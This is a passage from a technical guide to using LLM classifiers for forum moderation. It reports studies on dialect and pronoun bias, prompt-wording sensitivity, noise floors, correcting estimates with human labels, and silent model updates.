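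Classifiers can make both kinds of error about the same group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services missed coded hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and also flagged too much acceptable content about them.

### The speaker's dialect and identity

Other errors depend on the writer's dialect. Research on older classifiers found that they treated African American English more harshly. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study in which models trained on labels with this bias were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored text in African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity, on average, as text in Standard American English.

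In an early version of *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs on 3,000 labelled sentences from online forums, marking each with five speaker identities in turn: African American, British, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean. They did this in two ways. They stated the identity before the quoted sentence, as in "The Indian person said", and separately had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rewrite the sentence in the dialect. They counted how often an LLM's verdict flipped from the one it gave the unmarked sentence. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates across the five identities.

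| Model | Identity stated | Dialect rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4–24.0% | 12.1–15.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.5–13.3% | 20.0–23.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.0–3.7% | 8.9–12.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.8–2.3% | 7.7–10.7% |

The two stronger models rarely changed their verdicts in response to a stated identity, but they changed about one in ten when the text was rewritten in another dialect. The published version, by Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), tested three LLMs and one smaller language model. It also found that dialect changed more verdicts than a stated identity did, and that larger models were more consistent.

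These flips are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. British English caused as many flips as most other dialects, and more than African American English in three of the four models. The rewriting also sometimes changed the meaning. In one of the team's examples, a threat to shoot children became a call for "a good ol' fashioned British bashing" in the British version, and the verdict changed from hateful to not hateful. In another 2.5% of cases, Llama returned a refusal instead of a rewritten sentence. The direction of the flips is better evidence of unfair treatment than their number. Among sentences that a model had originally judged not hateful, the African American and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to be called hateful.

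The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends partly on who is speaking. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general LLMs and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and rated by at least five members of the relevant community. No system reliably agreed with the raters, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their classifications. The raters, however, answered assuming that the author belonged to the group. A forum's classifier usually has only the text, and for some posts no model could tell from the text alone whether the author belongs to the group.

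### The word "you"

A slice can also be defined by pronoun use. Yue compared LLM classifications with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments and found that the models often misclassified comments addressed to someone as attacks on them. The table gives false-alarm rates by the number of second-person words, such as "you" and "your", in a comment.

| | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
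| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The last row compares one randomly chosen rater's vote on each comment with the majority vote of the other raters. People also called more of these comments toxic when they contained "you", but the increase was about a tenth as large as Haiku's. Haiku is unlikely to have been picking up rudeness that the raters missed. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise offensive, it still called 42.9% toxic when they contained "you", compared with 8.3% when they didn't.

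Comments with many second-person words may also differ from others in other ways, such as containing more disagreement. Yue therefore changed the pronouns by a fixed rule. When "You're lecturing a fence post" became "They're lecturing a fence post", Haiku's label changed from toxic to not toxic. Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down a thread, changing "you" to "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. In a separate sample, changing "they" to "you" raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku labelled the originals and the edited versions together in shuffled order, so a difference between batches could not explain the result.

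A fixed rule can produce awkward sentences, so Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions. But no people rated the edited comments. The pronoun edit also reduced the share of toxic comments that Haiku caught, from 74.0% to 65.1%. Some insults may actually be milder when they are not aimed at the reader.

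This error could lead a researcher relying on Haiku to conclude wrongly that online discussions became more hostile as they went on. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those at the top of a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down, so Haiku made more false alarms deeper in a thread. With each level of replies, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's.

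Haiku's false rise disappeared among comments with the same number of second-person words. Rewriting all 24,116 comments in a 5% sample that contained such words removed two thirds of the rise. A stricter threshold, set on Haiku's 0-to-100 ratings to flag only as many comments as the crowd had called toxic, still left a third of the distortion (the gap between Haiku's slope and the crowd's).

Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased the distortion among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, even though it reveals whom "you" refers to. With that context, rewriting the pronouns in both comments removed only a quarter of the distortion among replies where at least one of the two comments addressed someone. Most of the rest came from exchanges in which both writers addressed someone, and the models may have treated the back-and-forth itself as a sign of hostility. Telling Haiku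 that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also increased the distortion. By contrast, human raters who saw the earlier comment called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who saw each reply alone.

All seven LLMs in the study flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least three times as often as those with none. This had little effect on the trend with depth in the five open models. Haiku also over-flagged text containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, by 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points when the question matched each forum's own labels, but not in conversations with chatbots. All the texts were in English.

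### Equal agreement, opposite conclusions

A routine check against human labels can miss this kind of error completely. Suppose a forum has 1,000 top-level comments and 1,000 deep replies, and people label 100 of each as toxic. Two classifiers each catch 80 of the 100 toxic comments in each group and make 100 false alarms across the two groups combined.

| | Top-level comments flagged | Deep replies flagged | Apparent change |
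|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | None |
| Classifier A | 80 correctly + 20 false alarms (10%) | 80 correctly + 80 false alarms (16%) | Up 6 points |
| Classifier B | 80 correctly + 80 false alarms (16%) | 80 correctly + 20 false alarms (10%) | Down 6 points |

Classifiers A and B each label 93% of comments correctly, with a kappa of 0.66. Yet toxicity appears to increase deeper in a thread when A labels the comments and to decrease when B does. The difference also affects people who write deep replies, because A wrongly flags 8.9% of the acceptable ones and B only 2.2%.

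Yue's data contain a similar case. When each model flagged as many comments as the crowd had called toxic, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than the open model Gemma 3 27B did, with a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26. But toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings, while it fell in both Gemma's ratings and the crowd's labels. Yue also proved that high overall agreement doesn't guarantee even the direction of the trend. On the news comments, a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level of depth to a rise of 1.65.

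A standard correction for known error rates increases the error here because it assumes that false alarms are equally common everywhere. It divides the apparent change by the share of toxic comments caught minus the overall false-alarm rate. For classifier A, this turns an apparent change of 6 points into 6 / (0.80 − 0.056) ≈ 8.1 points, when the true change is zero. Applied to Haiku's verdicts, the correction more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level.

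### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Yue's alternative, Threadsafe, has people label a sample and uses their answers to correct the estimate. The basic calculation is

corrected total = sum of predictions + sum over sampled texts of (human label − prediction) / probability of sampling

where a toxic label counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0. Classifier A flagged 160 deep replies. If people label a random fifth of the 1,000 replies, they should find about 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The differences add up to −12, and dividing by the sampling probability of 0.2 gives −60. The corrected total is 160 − 60 = 100, which matches the human labels. A real sample would miss the exact figure by chance, so the method also returns a confidence interval.

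Yue improves on this random sample by choosing more carefully which comments people label. First, the LLM and some cheaper classifiers score every comment, and people label a small pilot sample. A statistical model then learns to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation. People label more comments in four waves. Comments are more likely to be chosen if they strongly affect the trend being measured and the model is unsure about them. Each wave also includes some comments chosen at random, and the model learns from the new labels before the next wave.

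Because the sampling probabilities are known, the corrected estimate of a trend, such as the one with depth, is right on average even when the classifier is poor, although its interval is wider. In simulated audits on texts that already had human labels, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. On the news comments, the typical margin was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight decline from no change.

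Threadsafe does not correct individual verdicts. In the example, classifier A's 80 false alarms among the deep replies remain flagged, and people have looked at only about 16 of them. The method suits a researcher studying a trend or a platform reporting how common toxicity is. It treats the human labels as correct, so if the raters applied the wrong policy or lacked necessary context, the corrected figure reflects their errors.

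### Checking slices and editing one feature at a time

An operator who has to defend individual verdicts needs to know which kinds of comments the classifier gets wrong. This requires measuring errors separately on subsets of comments, or slices, which should be chosen before anyone looks at the results. Good candidates include target group, dialect, profanity, reclaimed slurs, second-person words, position in the thread and anything users often complain about. Simple rules can identify some of these, such as a word list for "you" or the forum's record of reply depth. Identifying dialect usually requires people who know it. Slices are better defined by features of the text than by the writer's identity, because guessing identity from an account is unreliable and intrusive.

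The next step is to calculate the false-alarm rate and the miss rate for each slice. Small slices often show large gaps by chance. As *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation pipeline, notes, the number that matters is the number of texts behind the rate, which can be much smaller than the slice. The margin of error for a gap between two separate slices is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n₁ + b × (1 − b) / n₂)

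where a and b are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of texts behind them. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 8% in one slice and 5% in another, with 200 acceptable texts in each. The gap is 3 points and the margin 4.8, so there may be no real difference. With 2,000 acceptable texts in each, the margin would be 1.5 points and the gap would be convincing. An operator who checks twenty slices should also expect about one to stand out by chance at this level, and should test any surprising result on new texts. It helps to calculate the same rates for a single human rater, since some slices are harder for people too.

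To find out why a slice has more errors, the operator can edit one feature and leave the rest of the text alone. Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with swear words in *Profanity as a cue*. They divided HateCheck sentences into four slices, hateful or not and with or without profanity, and asked the models only whether each sentence was hateful. Adding a general swear word to acceptable sentences that had none sharply reduced the accuracy of all the LLMs, though Llama Guard 3's fell less than that of the general models. Adding one to hateful sentences made little difference. The results of hiding profanity in hateful sentences were harder to interpret, because this sometimes removed part of what made a sentence hateful.

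People should reread a sample of the edited texts to check that the edits haven't changed the correct verdict. Where possible, the operator should make the edit in both directions, as Yue did with "you" and "they". The classifier should also relabel the original texts in the same run, because some verdicts change even without an edit.

The operator should count flips in each direction separately. For example, if changing "they" to "you" in 500 acceptable comments moves 40 from passed to flagged and 10 from flagged to passed, the flip rate is 10%, but the false-alarm rate rises by only 6 percentage points. If the reverse edit closes most of the gap between the slices, the feature is probably the main cause. If the gap remains, the slices probably differ in some other way, as they did with HateCheck's reclaimed slurs, and the operator can read the misclassified texts to find the next feature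 to edit.

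## Writing and testing the prompt

Editing the prompt of a prompted general model or a guard model can change its verdicts, whether or not the operator intends it to. Before comparing two prompts, the operator needs to know how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

### The noise floor

The simplest test is to run one prompt twice on the same comments and count the verdicts that flip. The share that flips is the noise floor, and a new prompt has had an effect only if it changes clearly more verdicts than that. The noise floor for Haiku on Yue's news comments was the 2.4% mentioned earlier, a share of all verdicts, including the many easy ones. Haiku flags about 22% of comments, so if equally many verdicts flipped in each direction, about one in nineteen flagged comments passed the second time.

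Many operators try to prevent this by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at zero the model always outputs the most probable one. On a hosted service, however, the probabilities can vary slightly between identical requests. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard arithmetic on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with traffic, which can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Identical requests may also run on different types of chip.

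These differences are tiny and matter only when two answers are almost tied. But in a reasoning model, a near-tie early on can change one word of the intermediate text, and everything after that word may then differ. An operator can avoid most of this variation by running a downloaded model with the same hardware, software and batch size each time. This is consistent with Hu's tests of open models, which found almost no variation.

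*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how often five hosted models gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Each model read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then answered "safe" or "unsafe". The team sent every prompt three times and compared the answers in pairs. The share of pairs that disagreed ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. When three runs are not unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so 6.8% means about one record in ten received a split verdict. The sample deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so a forum's comments may well produce less disagreement.

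### The definition and the examples

Changing the rule in the prompt changes the labels most. In Yue's test on Reddit conversations, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments when asked whether they were toxic and 14.8% of the same comments when asked whether they were hate speech. Many of these differences are correct, because an insult can be toxic without being hateful. But an operator who replaces "hate speech" with "toxic" while editing a prompt, thinking they mean the same thing, could triple the number of flags.

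The amount of detail in a prompt also matters. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many of which included images. The shortest prompt described each category of harm in a sentence, 242 words in all. Other versions added Bluesky's reasons for its rules, detailed rules and exceptions, or both, for a total of about 3,000 words. On a random sample of posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the share that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of human reviewers. One of the added exceptions allows crude language that doesn't attack a person or group. A one-sentence definition of rudeness leaves out such exceptions, and without them the models tended to be too strict.

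Adding instructions doesn't always help, though. As described earlier, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made its error with "you" worse.

Adding examples of past decisions is another way to explain a policy, but the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Majumdar and colleagues selected ten moderated posts per category in three ways and added ten safe posts. Across ten models, the average false-alarm rate on random posts was 13.6% with typical examples of each category, 17.2% with randomly chosen ones and 28.7% with the ones most similar to the post under review. A harmless post may resemble a harmful one only in its vocabulary, and the models probably copied the harmful post's label because of that resemblance. Much of the increase came from harmless posts that the models called "rude", which rose from 523 to 1,247.

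Gemini 3.5 Flash was much less affected and did about as well with typical examples as with the full written rules. But the examples made it 2.7 times as expensive to run, and GPT-5.6 Terra 32 times as expensive.

Examples can also improve agreement with human labels while making a particular error worse. Yue compared four prompts for Haiku, and the one with eight labelled examples agreed best with the crowd, raising kappa from 0.25 to 0.27. The examples also increased Haiku's false rise in toxicity with reply depth, from 1.24 to 1.53 percentage points per level. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased this error more, to 2.07. Choosing the prompt with the highest kappa would therefore have made the classifier less fair to people who write replies deep in a thread.

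### The order of the options and the answer scale

Hu tested two small changes to the Safety-Flag prompt on four models and three benchmarks, making 12 combinations. One change reworded the instructions. The other swapped the letters, so that A meant leaving the text alone and B meant flagging it. For each combination, Hu checked whether the model's more common type of error, false alarms or misses, stayed the same. It stayed the same in 11 of the 12 combinations after the rewording, but swapping the letters reversed it in four. The table shows the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate for some of the combinations.

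| Model and benchmark | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |

With the original letters, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable actions in the Ethics set and missed few of the immoral ones. With the letters swapped, it missed nearly half of the immoral actions and rarely flagged acceptable ones. Its accuracy fell only from about 84% to 75%, which does not show that its errors had changed from mostly false alarms to mostly misses.

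A model's error rates can change greatly between prompts even when the direction of its errors stays the same. Rewording the instructions cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%, but its error direction counts as unchanged because false alarms still outnumbered misses.

The pattern suggests that some models lean towards a particular letter. Gemma-2-9B answered A more often than the texts justified in both versions, so it flagged too much when A meant "flag" and too little when A meant "do not flag". OLMo-2-7B leaned towards B on two of the three benchmarks. An operator who can read token probabilities can cancel much of this effect by asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds:

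log-odds = ln(flag probability / (1 − flag probability))

A constant bias towards option A raises the log-odds of flagging in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so averaging the two log-odds removes it. If a comment has a flag probability of 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41, which average 0.90, and the corrected flag probability is about 0.71. The correction is incomplete if the bias varies from text to text, and it doubles the number of calls. These were small open models, and a current hosted model may show little of this effect, but testing for it takes one extra run.

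The answer scale determines which thresholds are available. Yue's main prompt offered Haiku four answers. Haiku rated 22% of the news comments "toxic" or "very toxic", but it rated only 0.9% "very toxic", and those included just 6% of the comments that the crowd had called toxic. Yue could not set a threshold that flagged a share between 0.9% and 22%. With the 0-to-100 rating, Yue could flag as many comments as the crowd had, and kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.31. This gain can't be attributed to the scale alone, because the rating prompt also used Perspective's definition of toxicity.

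Reversing the order of the four answers, or replacing them with a yes-or-no question, left most of Haiku's false rise with depth in place. The rise fell from 1.19 points per level to 1.07 with the reversed scale and to 0.91 with the yes-or-no question. Yue did not report how many individual verdicts changed, and many could have changed even though the trend stayed similar.

### Context and personas

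Extra context helps most when it explains something the model does not know. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 194 chatbot requests that contained slang or referred to events from after July 2024, around the end of most of the models' training data. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06 on average. Explanations from other requests made little difference. Explaining local terms in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese requests did not consistently help, probably because most of the models already knew them. A short glossary in the prompt may therefore help on a forum whose users coin new insults.

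Adding the comment being answered to the prompt is riskier. It increased Haiku's errors with "you" and also changed how the model classified insults. Without the earlier comment, Haiku caught 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. With it, Haiku caught 69% and 73%. The open model Qwen2.5-7B showed a larger gap, catching 17% and 27%. Yue suggests that a toxic reply looks less toxic next to a toxic comment. A forum that includes the thread in its prompt may therefore be more lenient towards people who join a fight than towards those who start one.

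Even irrelevant text can affect verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review committee notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of change but also the highest noise floor, so some of its changes were probably noise. Still, administrative text is better left out of the prompt.

Some prompts also assign the model a persona. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 16 personas based on the Myers-Briggs personality types and asked them to classify posts as hate speech or not. When Qwen2.5-7B classified about 20,600 tweets, the disagreement between two personas ranged from 8% to 63% of the tweets, depending on the pair. The pair that disagreed most differed in only one of the four Myers-Briggs traits.

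Under one persona of that pair, the model leaned towards "yes" for every tweet, so the 63% disagreement means that it answered "no" to 63% of them under the other. People had already labelled all of these tweets as either hateful or merely offensive. That distinction is hard to make, so the tweets leave more room for disagreement than ordinary comments would. The models were also small. But a moderation policy doesn't need a personality, so the operator can avoid the problem by leaving it out.

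### Twelve wordings of one rule

Giving the model a professional role seems to matter much less than giving it a personality. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, April 2026) compared 12 prompts that used the same definition of harm. Half described the model as an expert safety evaluator, while the others only stated the task. Within each group, half the prompts asked for a claim-by-claim assessment and the rest for an assessment of the answer as a whole. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The only judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which used all 12 prompts to assess six chatbots' answers to 400 potentially harmful requests. The study didn't test user comments.

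The measured share of harmful answers from one chatbot, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. The expert role made little difference, as the average rate across the six chatbots was 11.4% with it and 12.9% without it. Most of the variation came from differences in wording that were not meant to matter. Among the three prompts that assigned the expert role and asked for a claim-by-claim assessment, DeepSeek's rate ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. Its rate was highest with the third wording in all four combinations, so that wording seems to have made the judgments stricter in general.

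Requests for copyrighted text appear to account for most of this variation. Their measured rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 percentage points across the prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Whether a paraphrase of a song is harmful depends heavily on how the rule is read, and the prompts apparently led to different readings. The judge found no harmful answers in the harassment category under any prompt, so the constant rate there is only weak evidence that harassment verdicts are stable.

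The study has no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 prompts was most accurate. Its main lesson for a forum is that rewording the prompt matters most where the policy is vague, such as on the boundary between rudeness and harassment.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Counting label flips alone doesn't show whether a model is responding to new wording, which is unwanted, or to a new rule, which is wanted. A model that ignored the policy completely would pass every rewording test but be useless to a forum with its own rules.

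To measure unwanted sensitivity, Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three people checked that each rewrite preserved the rules' strength and scope, the exceptions, the burden of proof, the default decision and the level of risk that counted as a violation. To measure wanted sensitivity, the team replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The table's two rewrite columns show flips above the noise floor.

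| Model | Identical reruns | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

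Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips also occurred when the prompt stayed the same, so without the correction for noise it would have looked like one of the models most sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the test, showed no flips above the noise floor.

The figures don't support the team's conclusion that the models respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. For every model, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite, and all but one of those changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Still, even among clear cases, equivalent rewrites changed between 2.7% and 6.5% of the four smaller models' verdicts beyond the noise. In one case, an agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but a model called this unsafe in every run. The model switched to the correct verdict only after the team moved an irrelevant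 exception to the front of the policy, which should have made no difference.

Sensitivity to rewording also depended on the policy. Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one. An operator can't rely on a published ranking and has to test the models on the forum's own rules.

Alloula and colleagues gave their 13 models a harder test, using policies that departed from the standard one. One policy declared every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another banned any mention of a sensitive topic, even in a request for information about support. On the multilingual requests, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under these policies, but only about 5% did. The models were also about as accurate without any policy as with the standard one. They seem to have relied mostly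 on an idea of safety learned in training, which happened to match the standard policy.

Two further tests suggest that the models understood the instructions. Most had no trouble applying a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and a few others still made many errors on requests that would ordinarily count as harmful. When the prompt used "class 1" and "class 2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", with the same definitions, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to a new policy. Operators with unusual rules can try neutral labels too, although these may also make a model more likely to follow bad rules.

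These results conflict less with the large shifts in the previous table than they seem to. Weng and colleagues made one policy more lenient overall and counted how many verdicts changed, without checking whether each one should have. Alloula and colleagues reversed particular rules and knew which verdicts had to change. A model can become more lenient when told to and still keep flagging a specific topic that the policy now allows.

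The Bluesky study, published in September 2026, had more reassuring results, but its high agreement rates could hide many changed flags. As the instructions grew from short descriptions to the full policy, the open model Gemma 4 made the same flag decision on 95% of random posts, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. Human reviewers judged only 2.7% of these posts harmful, and a model that flags few posts has few flags to lose. If a longer prompt reduces its flags from 80 of 1,000 posts to 40 of those same 80, 96% of its decisions stay the same even though half of its flags disappear.

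The changes in the Bluesky study were mostly improvements, since the models moved closer to the human reviewers. The longer prompts also explained one set of rules more fully, without contradicting what the models had learned. Together, the studies suggest that a detailed policy is likely to help a forum with fairly conventional rules, but that a forum whose rules are looser or stricter than most platforms' should expect difficulty getting the model to follow them.

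Guard models may be harder to steer with a prompt than general models. Majumdar and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 4's built-in categories with Bluesky's policy, which raised its F1 on random posts from 0.14 to 0.24. The general model Meta built it from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, a guard model trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of the random posts, compared with 10% for its base model. These figures rest on fewer than 30 harmful posts, but both guards also wrongly flagged more posts from verified news, government and academic accounts than their base models did.

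### A procedure for testing a prompt

The operator should first divide the labelled test set into two parts, one for comparing prompts and one held out for testing the winner. Otherwise the winning prompt will look better than it is. Suppose 12 prompts all have a true miss rate of 25%, and the operator measures each on a different set of 76 toxic comments. The best of them would appear to miss only about 17%, by luck. The effect is smaller when all the prompts label the same comments, because they tend to miss the same ones, but it does not vanish. The held-out part gives a fair estimate only if the operator uses it once, on the chosen prompt.

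Next, the operator runs the current prompt three times, preferably at different times of day, to measure the noise floor. The operator then runs equivalent versions of the prompt once each; four are enough to start with. These should vary the sentence structure, the vocabulary, the order of the rules and the position of the exceptions. Someone who did not write them should check that they still mean the same thing, for instance with the list of features that Weng and colleagues used. A version that turns "must not" into "should avoid" doesn't belong in this test because it changes the rule. Finally, the operator runs all five prompts once with the answer options swapped. This comes to 12 runs in total, or 12,000 calls for 1,000 comments.

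For each version,

excess flip rate = flip rate against the original prompt − noise floor

Suppose that running the same prompt twice changes the labels of 2.4% of 1,000 comments, and rewording it changes 6%. The difference is 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 1.8 points, so the wording probably matters. The right response depends on which way the labels changed. If 50 of the 60 changed comments went from passed to flagged, the new wording is mainly stricter, and an operator with access to scores may be able to compensate by raising the threshold. If 30 went each way, the share of flagged comments is the same, but the two prompts flag different sets of comments. Reading those 60 comments often reveals an ambiguous rule, and clarifying it also helps human moderators.

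Answers that the software can't read should be counted separately. When Weng and colleagues counted Gemini 3 Flash's malformed answers as flips, its excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites rose from 7.6% to 26.6%. The operator of a live system should decide in advance whether to respond to an unreadable answer by retrying, letting the content through or sending it to a moderator.

A separate test checks whether the model follows the policy. The operator reverses one rule in the prompt and has the model label a small set of comments under both versions. If 60 verdicts should change and only 20 do, the model is mostly applying its own standard. An even simpler check is to run the prompt without the policy. If almost no verdicts change, the policy may match what the model learned in training, but the operator has no evidence that a future change to the rules will take effect. The test comments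 should not contain instructions aimed at the classifier, since those are a form of attack and need a different test.

When choosing between prompts, the operator should compare false-alarm and miss rates, overall and by slice, as well as agreement with the labels. Yue's eight-example prompt shows why agreement alone is not enough. If several prompts perform equally well, the one with the fewest excess flips is the safest choice.

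An operator who can't find a stable wording can run several prompts and take the majority verdict. If three prompts each misjudged 10% of comments independently, the majority would be wrong on only

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

However, prompts for the same model are far from independent. If all three lead it to misclassify the same comments, voting won't correct the errors. No prompt that Yue tried removed Haiku's false rise with depth, so a vote among them would probably have kept it. Voting is more likely to help with comments whose classification changes with small differences in prompt wording. Neither Weng and colleagues nor Zhang tested voting, but both suggest it for further research.

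Three prompts also cost three times as much as one, and five cost five times as much. The operator can reduce the cost by running one prompt on every comment and the others only on comments that score near the threshold. If a tenth of comments score in that range, five prompts cost only 1.4 times as much as one. This method doesn't correct comments that the first prompt misclassifies with scores far from the threshold, and it requires scores that the model may not provide.

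The operator should store the exact text of the chosen prompt with the model version, the settings and the test results. The rejected prompts are also worth keeping, because a different wording can work best when the model changes.

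## Testing a change of model version

The results of a prompt test apply only to the model version tested, which the provider may later replace. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), a study of toxicity detection, reports that OpenAI had changed the model behind the general name gpt-3.5-turbo twice by November 2023. Developers' programs kept running, and nothing in them showed that the model had changed. An unannounced change to the model behind an unchanged service name is called a silent update.

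Calling a dated snapshot prevents silent updates, but only until the provider withdraws it. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022 and scheduled its retirement for January 2024. The replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, came out in September 2023, which left about four months for testing. Perspective never offered its users snapshots, and they lose the service at the end of 2026. Notice periods vary, so an operator should record the retirement date of every snapshot in use and start testing its successor as soon as one is available.

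### Perspective's unannounced retraining

Some of the earliest evidence that updates alter toxicity scores comes from Perspective. In 2020 researchers released RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, with their Perspective scores. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues sent the same openings to Perspective again in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number that scored above 0.5, the threshold for toxic, had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way.

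Many of these changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" from 0.84 to 0.11. The team listed only the largest changes and collected no human labels, so these examples don't show how much more accurate the newer version was overall.

Scores from different versions of a classifier aren't comparable, even if the newer version is more accurate. Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings, to measure how toxic a language model's writing is. The model continues each opening 25 times, Perspective scores the continuations, and the researchers average the highest score for each opening. In a summary of the study, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's result on toxic openings fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when a later version of Perspective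 rescored the same text. Suppose a new model gets 0.65 on the later version. It looks less toxic than GPT-3 if compared with the published 0.75, but it is slightly more toxic when the same version scores both.

The rescoring also changed rankings. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored models as it added them. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models. The share of toxic text changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Jigsaw ran a mailing list but had said it could not notify users of every update. A forum that reports each year how toxic its comments are would have the same problem unless it rescored earlier years' comments with the current version.

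### Five GPT models and four prompts

Ma and colleagues tested how changing the model affects a prompted classifier. They used five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family and treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update from the older model to the newer one. They tested the models on 1,000 news comments from the Civil Comments collection, 41 of them toxic, and 174 discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site, 74 of them toxic. They used four prompts: a short instruction before the text, the same instruction after it, a detailed description of toxicity, and the short instruction with two examples. The table gives accuracy on the news comments.

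| Model and release | Short, before text | Short, after text | Detailed | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, March 2022 | 80.3% | 58.7% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| text-davinci-003, November 2022 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
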